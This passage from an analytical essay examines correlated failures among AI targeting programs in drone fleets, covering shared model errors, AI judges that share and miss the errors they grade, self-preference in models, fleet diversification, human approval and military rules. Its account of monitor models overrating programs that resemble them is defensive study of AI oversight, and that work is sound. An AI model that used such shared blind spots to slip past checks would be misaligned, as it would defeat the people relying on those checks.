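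Mistakes in the official answers may explain part of this. When an official answer is wrong, two models that both give the correct one appear to share an error. Such cases make up a larger proportion of an accurate model's apparent errors.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem with a different kind of test. Seven models faced the same 64 situations in a simulated financial market. The researchers removed the part of each trade that a gap between the asset's price and its true value would explain, then compared what remained. The more capable the two models in a pair were, the more closely these remainders matched. The seven models form only 21 pairs, so one unusual model could have affected several of them, but the result agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding.

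The studies disagree about how much it helps to use models from different companies. Turkmen and colleagues found a clear benefit on medical questions, where the hidden correlation was about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family of models and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Kim and colleagues found a much smaller benefit: two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a company, and Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish models of the same family from the rest. Changing supplier probably helps somewhat, but an army that buys the best model from each of two companies may get less variety than it expects.

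Ross and colleagues also tested what happens when AI traders all receive the same false information. They filled simulated markets with copies of one model and with traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value when more of the traders were AI. The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments a round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, the average pricing error was then five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders.

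The same comments misled all three models in this experiment, including two from rival companies, so a market divided among them would probably have gone wrong too. A false intelligence report sent to every drone could have a similar effect, regardless of who made them. Ross and colleagues don't claim that their results apply outside simulated markets, however.

### Judges that share the errors they judge

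Companies often use one AI model to mark another's answers, because people are slow and expensive. If an army tested targeting programs this way, the marking model could share the programs' errors and mark wrong answers as correct.

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. The judge gets 100 of those 200 wrong and answers all the others correctly. If the two choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both err, the judge accepts 60 wrong answers as right. The model scores 86% instead of its true 80%.

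Kim and colleagues found that each model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, often by more if they came from its own company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. A buyer who relied on such a judge might therefore choose a program because it resembled the judge.

Models may also favour their own work. Ghanem cites experiments by Panickssery and colleagues in which models recognised and preferred text they had written. He argues that separation between organisations is no longer good evidence that their checks are independent. Two companies can have different owners, managers and budgets and still build on the same AI model.

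Ghanem proposes measuring independence directly by comparing how often the judge misses a program's own errors with how often it misses errors that somebody else planted. If it misses 30% of the program's errors and only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is three, and the judge shares some of the program's weaknesses. A ratio of one would indicate independence. The test works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones, which may be difficult to arrange.

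Some checks don't depend on learned judgement. A simple program that compares a target's coordinates with a list of hospitals will not mistake a covered load for a launcher, because it checks only the location. It can still fail, but for reasons largely unrelated to the errors it is meant to catch.

### From test questions to targets

None of these experiments tested a weapon, and their results would not apply directly to one, because correlation depends on the task as well as the programs. When Fortuna and Bertalanič asked nearly the same models how many objects were in various containers, the correlation was 0.73 within a model and 0.37 between models, well below the 0.91 and 0.59 for general estimates. The container figures are imprecise because they come from only 15 questions. A study of lorries and launchers could produce higher or lower correlations than either set of questions did.

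In war the mix of easy and hard cases also depends on the enemy. In the earlier example, 1% of vehicles fool half of all programs. If the enemy disguises more vehicles, so that 20% do, two separately written programs will misjudge the same 5% of vehicles, twenty times as many as before. Yet ρ falls from about 0.50 to 0.44, because errors are now common enough that more of them coincide by chance. A planner who watched only the correlation would wrongly conclude that the two programs had become safer.

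Research on image recognition gives some reason to expect shared errors there too. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes designed to make one neural network misclassify a picture often caused errors in other networks, including some trained on different pictures. Those networks are long out of date, but Ghanem lists inputs that transfer from one model to another among the risks for models with a common origin.

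If such inputs also transfer between modern targeting programs, a pattern that an enemy developed against one captured drone might fool drones from other makers. The enemy would first have to make the pattern work on a muddy lorry seen from an unknown angle, which is much harder than altering a digital picture.

Military programs might share more errors than civilian ones if photographs of a rare launcher are so scarce that every supplier trains on the same few hundred. They might share fewer if they use different sensors, since paint that fools a camera may not fool a radar. Published tests of language models can't show which effect is larger.

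In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared which pictures people and image-recognition networks got wrong. Networks of different designs tended to fail on the same pictures as one another, and people tended to fail on the same pictures as other people, but the networks' errors had little in common with the people's. The networks are old and the pictures were not of targets. If the same holds for weapons, a person could be a more independent check on a targeting program than a second program would be. But, as Ghanem points out, the person's judgement would be independent only if he looked at the target before seeing the program's answer.

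## What a mixed force would gain and cost

An army that owns several targeting programs can use them in three ways. It can divide its fleet so that different drones run different programs, have several programs vote on each target, or let one program choose targets and give another a veto. Each use relies on the programs failing at least partly independently. Voting and vetoes can reduce the average number of errors, whereas dividing the fleet only changes how many drones fail together.

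### Dividing the fleet among four designs

Suppose a force replaces its thousand identical machines, which all fail together in 1% of operations, with four designs of 250 machines each. If each design independently has a 1% chance of failing as a type, the expected number of failed machines per operation is still ten (4 × 250 × 1%). The chance that at least one design fails rises to 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, but a failure now usually involves 250 machines instead of 1,000.

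Under the square rule, expected harm is the variance plus the square of the mean. Each design adds 250² × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 619, to the variance. Four independent designs therefore give an expected harm of 2,475 + 100, or about 2,600, compared with 10,000 for the uniform fleet.

If the designs' failures have a correlation of 0.6, the variance is 1 + 3 × 0.6, or 2.8, times as large as it would be if they failed independently, and expected harm is about 7,000. Four designs are then equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. Different language models' errors in estimating quantities had a similar correlation of 0.59, but targeting programs' failures could be more or less correlated.

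The square rule also makes the mixed force look better than some other rules do. If one wrongful strike is enough to start a war, using four designs instead of one nearly quadruples the risk. The same is true if the army loses the war after fifty wrongful engagements in one operation, because any one of the four designs can cause that many. The army would then need more than forty independent designs in equal shares to bring the risk back below 1%. But if it can survive 250 failures and not 500, two designs have to fail together, and the risk falls to 0.06% if the designs fail independently.

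The fleet must also be divided fairly evenly. If one design makes up 70% of the machines and three others make up 10% each, expected harm under the square rule is about 5,200, twice that of an even split. Real purchases can be this lopsided. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that the Replicator programme had delivered only hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline, most of them Switchblade munitions.

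### Voting and checking

Every machine could carry three separately made programs and attack only if at least two of them approve the target. As in N-version programming, a mistaken attack would then require two programs to err on the same target, which would cut a 1% error rate to about 0.03% if their errors are independent. A checking program works similarly, except that it and the program it checks both have to approve the target, so either can block the attack.

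The table compares these arrangements for a thousand machines, assuming that when a combination of programs fails, it fails on every machine that carries it. The correlated column is for programs that share one outcome in 60% of operations and fail independently in the rest. The last column is for programs that each overlook one real launcher in ten, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Expected wrongful engagements, if independent | Expected harm under the square rule, if independent | Expected harm under the square rule, at a correlation of 0.6 | Real launchers missed |
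|---|---|---|---|---|
| One design | 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
| Fleet divided among four designs | 10 | 2,600 | 7,000 | 10% |
| Three programs vote | 0.3 | 300 | 6,100 | 2.8% |
| One program checks another | 0.1 | 100 | 6,000 | 19% |

Even at a correlation of 0.6, voting and checking cut the expected number of wrongful engagements from ten to about six. Someone who cares only about the average number of wrongful deaths therefore has a reason to want voting and checking, but no reason to divide the fleet.

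To vote, however, the programs all need to see the target before the shot. Three programs on one drone can share a camera, but mud on the lens will mislead all of them. They also have to share a small computer, which leaves each with less computing power. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models that can run on small devices already perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

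If the programs are on separate drones, three drones have to reach each target and exchange their votes over a radio link that the enemy may be jamming. A thousand drones could then attack only 333 targets at a time. Against an incoming missile, there may be no time to vote.

A second program that only checks targets can be cheaper to build because it does not have to find them, and it may need only a list of hospitals. But if it judges each target separately and blocks an attack whenever it is unsure, it will also protect many of the enemy's launchers. An army that loses soldiers to those launchers will be tempted to switch the program off.

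### Warheads, airliners and drone boats

The United States has long kept more than one type of nuclear warhead for the same missile. Its land-based Minuteman missiles can carry the W78 or the W87, and its Trident submarine missiles can carry the W76 or the W88. The Defense Department explained in a 2013 report on nuclear employment strategy that if one type failed, the military could load another onto the same kind of missile, or put more warheads on a different part of the nuclear force.

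Warheads of one type can share a fault. In the 1960s, about three-quarters of one version of the W47, a warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, were reportedly defective. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, so it can't settle doubts about an ageing warhead by exploding one. Keeping a second type guards against every warhead failing to work because of the same fault. It doesn't protect against a warhead exploding by accident, and it adds another design that might do so. Warheads are therefore a good precedent for an army that worries mainly about all its drones stopping at once, but a poor one for an army that worries about attacks on the wrong target.

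Airliners are a better precedent for checking. American and European safety rules require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe and that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean less than one per billion flight hours. Airbus engineers cited the danger of a common design fault when they explained the A320's flight controls. The aircraft has two types of flight-control computer, with different processors and software. Each computer has one channel that calculates commands and another, with different software, that checks them. If the channels disagree by too much, the computer switches itself off and another takes over.

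Boeing built less diversity into the 777. Its main flight computers use three types of processor, but they run programs compiled from the same source code. Boeing had considered having separate teams write the software, but its engineers concluded that the teams would need so much help interpreting the requirements that they would no longer be independent.

An airliner's computers have an easier task than targeting programs. They measure the motion of the same aircraft many times a second, so a wrong command soon produces a disagreement, and another computer can take over with little effect on the passengers. Unlike targeting programs, they also don't face enemies who use painted patterns to deceive them. If a drone detects a disagreement only after it has fired, a backup can't undo the shot.

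Replicator's drone boats are the closest of these precedents to a mixed force of weapons, though they were unarmed. In June 2025 the Navy was testing boats of one model with autonomy software from two companies, L3Harris and Anduril, according to Katrina Manson's book, as quoted by Isegoria. The account describes the Pentagon's purpose as testing both products and includes no official reason for having two. The boat that capsized its towboat that month ran L3Harris's software, and the boats that stopped in May ran Anduril's. With two suppliers, the Navy could in principle have withdrawn the boats that used one company's software and kept the others at sea.

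After the June accident, the rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons. This should make both products safer, and it would be perverse to forbid it just to keep them different. But companies that study the same accidents and adopt the same remedies will probably make their programs more alike, and any mistaken remedy they share will put the same fault in both.

### Why the Pentagon buys AI from several companies

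The US military buys AI models from several developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Steckler, OpenAI and Google signed Pentagon contracts without the guardrails that Anthropic had demanded.

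In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump complained that earlier administrations had fostered "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from multiple vendors. The stated aim was to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national-security staff. The memorandum also calls for a supply chain that nobody can cut in wartime, and for contracts that prevent any company from disabling an AI system that a mission depends on.

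These are good reasons to have a second supplier, but they concern whether a model will be available, not whether two models will make the same mistake. An army that fears losing its supplier can keep another company's model in reserve and switch to it when needed. The replacement may share nearly every error of the original and still serve that purpose. To guard against shared errors, the army would have to measure how often the two models fail together, and then run both.

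The same memorandum also orders the agencies to set up exchanges of data and models for the missions they have in common. An official could therefore comply with every part of it by buying models from four companies and then using the same one everywhere for a given task.

### What variety costs

Four designs have to share the money and time that could go to testing one. If engineers run 3,000 trials of a single design without a failure, they can conclude that its failure rate is below 0.1%. If they split those trials evenly among four designs and again see no failures, they can conclude only that each design's rate is below 0.4%, because each gets 750 trials.

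Engineers who divide their tests among several designs will also find fewer of the flaws in each one. Suppose a design has a flaw that appears once in 2,000 trials. Engineers have a 78% chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 trials, but only a 31% chance if they divide those trials equally among four designs and test each 750 times. If they repair every flaw they see, this one remains in service 22% of the time after 3,000 trials and 69% of the time after 750. Dividing the tests therefore makes each design about three times as likely to keep such a flaw.

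The failure rate a mixed force can tolerate depends on the correlation between its designs. Under the square rule, four independent designs could each fail in 3.6% of operations and do no more expected harm than one design that fails in 1%. If their correlation is 0.6, that limit falls to 1.4%. At these rates, the expected number of wrongful engagements would be 36 or 14, compared with ten for the single design, so an army would accept more ordinary errors in return for smaller mass failures.

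An army that has already chosen the best design must add others that may be worse. At a correlation of 0.6, it could hardly justify buying a program that erred twice as often just to add variety. It would often do better to buy only the best program and spend the savings on testing it.

A mixed force also gives an enemy more programs to attack. If he has a 10% chance of breaking into any one of them, independently of the rest, he has a 34% chance of breaking into at least one of four. Breaking into one would give him control of 250 drones instead of 1,000. In a full-scale war the army might prefer this higher chance of a smaller loss, but an enemy who wants to provoke a border incident needs only one drone.

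Machines of different designs also have to work beside one another. With four designs, each update to one creates three new pairings, so if the makers update every design once a month, engineers must test 144 new pairings a year. The Japan Times reported that two drone boats from rival makers, Saronic and BlackSea, collided off California in July 2025. The difference in design may not have been the cause, since two identical boats could also collide if one stalled. But software written for boats that stop in one way may not be prepared for a boat that stops in another.

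Such machines already have trouble exchanging information. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, each American drone maker supplies its own software for directing its drones. In May 2026 the Army brought major contractors together at Fort Carson to make their systems communicate. Each added design makes this harder, and a commander whose drones can't share their positions may have to keep them apart.

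### Shared parts beneath different brands

To remedy this fragmentation, CSIS proposes a common layer of software, owned by the military, that can direct drones from any maker. Ukraine already has something like this in a program called Delta, which combines information from the roughly 400 types of drone it uses and keeps them from getting in one another's way. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll praised Delta to the Senate for connecting every drone and sensor in one network.

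Ukraine's drones vary widely but depend on a common program. CSIS expects such programs eventually to choose targets as well. If the common program marks a bread lorry as a launcher, drones from any manufacturer will hit the lorry if they simply attack the position they receive. Suppose each of the four designs still fails in 1% of operations, but 60% of those failures come from the common program. The correlation between the designs is then about 0.6, and expected harm under the square rule is again about 7,000.

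Different brands can share hardware too. Steckler notes that Russian and Ukrainian drones have both used Nvidia's Jetson processors. Many makers depend on China for batteries and simpler chips. The United States restricts Chinese parts in its weapons, which removes that common dependency, but makers may then depend on the same few remaining suppliers.

The Pentagon's software rules may add to the overlap. Under a policy that took effect in September 2026, departments are to reuse existing software where they can and share custom code with one another, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Some classified and military systems are exempt. Reuse saves money, and code that many teams have tested is often better than new code. But a mistake in a shared mapping library would reach every drone that used it.

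The same policy requires software teams to record which AI models, versions and important datasets they used to generate or test a program. An official could use these records to discover that two suppliers had relied on the same AI model to write their targeting code, which counting brands would not reveal. The records could show where to test for correlated failures, but not how strong the correlation is.

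The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command might be able to audit the whole military this way. Vincent reports that it is meant to bring scattered drone efforts under a single headquarters and begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission emphasises speed, scale and low cost. A headquarters that sees every purchase could limit how much of the force depends on one program, but it could also save money by giving everyone the same one.

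### Limits that need no second design

An army can also limit a mass failure without buying another design. It can release updates in stages, restrict how many machines are active, let their authority to attack expire, or require a person to approve each attack.

With staged updates, which CrowdStrike adopted after its failure, engineers might send a new version to 20 drones two days before the rest. If the update contains a fault that appears within a day, at most 20 drones fail. The army has a mixed force for those two days, but the two versions differ only in what the engineers changed, so both still contain any old flaw the update didn't fix.

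A cap on active machines protects against old flaws too, because grounded machines can't attack anything. Suppose the army keeps its single design but sends out 250 machines at a time, with four groups taking turns over four operations. If each operation has an independent 1% chance of triggering the flaw, an average of ten machines fail in total, the same as with a thousand machines in one operation. Under the square rule, the total expected harm is 4 × 1% × 250², or 2,500. This is about as low as with four independent designs, and the commander can also ground the remaining groups after the first failure.

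The cap achieves this without a second supplier, but the work takes four times as long. It is useful for patrols and for the first weeks of a new weapon's service. If a thousand enemy drones attack, a commander who keeps 750 of his own on the ground could lose far more than the cap would save. The cap must also cover all machines that share a program, since separate limits on four brands do little if all four run the same targeting software.

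Authority that expires limits the harm even when the commander can't reach his machines. In the earlier example, a failing fleet made a hundred wrongful engagements an hour during a ten-hour operation. If permission to attack lapses after one hour unless headquarters renews it, a fleet that is out of contact makes at most a hundred, even if nobody discovers the fault. But the enemy can then disarm the fleet by jamming the renewal signal. Staggered expiry times would at least keep the machines from all losing their authority at once.

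Human approval of every attack can prevent the first wrongful engagement, which no cap or time limit can do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt.

Five seconds is very little time to examine a lorry, but the rule would still slow a faulty fleet. If a thousand drones need one operator's approval at the same time, he will take at least 83 minutes to approve them all, and someone else may notice the mistake in that time. With a hundred operators, the whole fleet could attack within 50 seconds, so an army that hires more operators to keep its fleet fast loses most of this protection.

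The group itself warns that supervision turns into rubber-stamping when people trust the machine and have little time. Steckler reports that an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said adding Claude to the Maven targeting system raised the number of targets it could process from 1,000 a day to 5,000. If 1% of those were wrong, people would have to catch fifty mistakes a day among thousands of sound proposals.

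The exemption for urgent defence would probably cover the Patriot in its automatic mode, and Patriots have already shot down friendly aircraft. A person can't approve attacks by a drone that has lost its radio link, a situation that Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the strongest operational case for autonomy. Armies are therefore likely to give up human approval first in situations where a fleet is hardest to stop.

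According to NDTV, the American targeting doctrine of April 2026 anticipates a change from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

### What American and international rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A small update to a targeting program would therefore not require a new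 review, even though a small file caused the CrowdStrike failure.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intends, and otherwise to stop or request further instructions, which is a form of expiring authority. Engineers must retest a weapon's critical safety features after changes to it. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can include a decision to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets, so a person does not have to approve every attack.

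Some of this could reduce the harm of a fleet-wide failure. The original 2012 directive was already meant to minimise the "probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks, FAS reported, and it listed coding errors and cyber attacks among the causes. But the directive does not limit how many copies of an approved weapon may operate at once. It also does not require anyone to estimate the total damage those copies could do, or to measure how often two designs fail together. A reviewer could raise these questions, but a weapon could also pass because each copy seems reliable enough on its own.

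The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review in cases of "urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told the publication that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. It doesn't have to report how many machines a waiver covers, but members of Congress could ask once they are notified.

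In his memorandum, Trump ordered an update to the directive, due in early September 2026, and a review every year after that, but the Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new version. The memorandum doesn't mention shared failures, but it calls for AI systems that are reliable, robust and controllable, so an update could address such failures.

Other recent rules emphasise speed. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services not to repeat a safety review of the same counter-drone system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but if the first reviewers miss a flaw, the other services may rely on their approval and adopt the flaw too. But the memo provides for temporary approvals, which would give officials a chance to reconsider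 a weapon once they know how it behaves in the field.

International rules are less developed. A week of UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The talks require consensus, so any country can block a rule.

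The November agreement therefore places no binding limit on fleet-wide failure. In 2023, however, the countries in these talks accepted a report that called for limits, where necessary, on how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area and on what scale. A limit on scale could become a cap on the number of active machines. For the cap to prevent a mass failure, the countries would have to count every machine that runs the same program, including those with different brand names, and would need some way to inspect one another's software.
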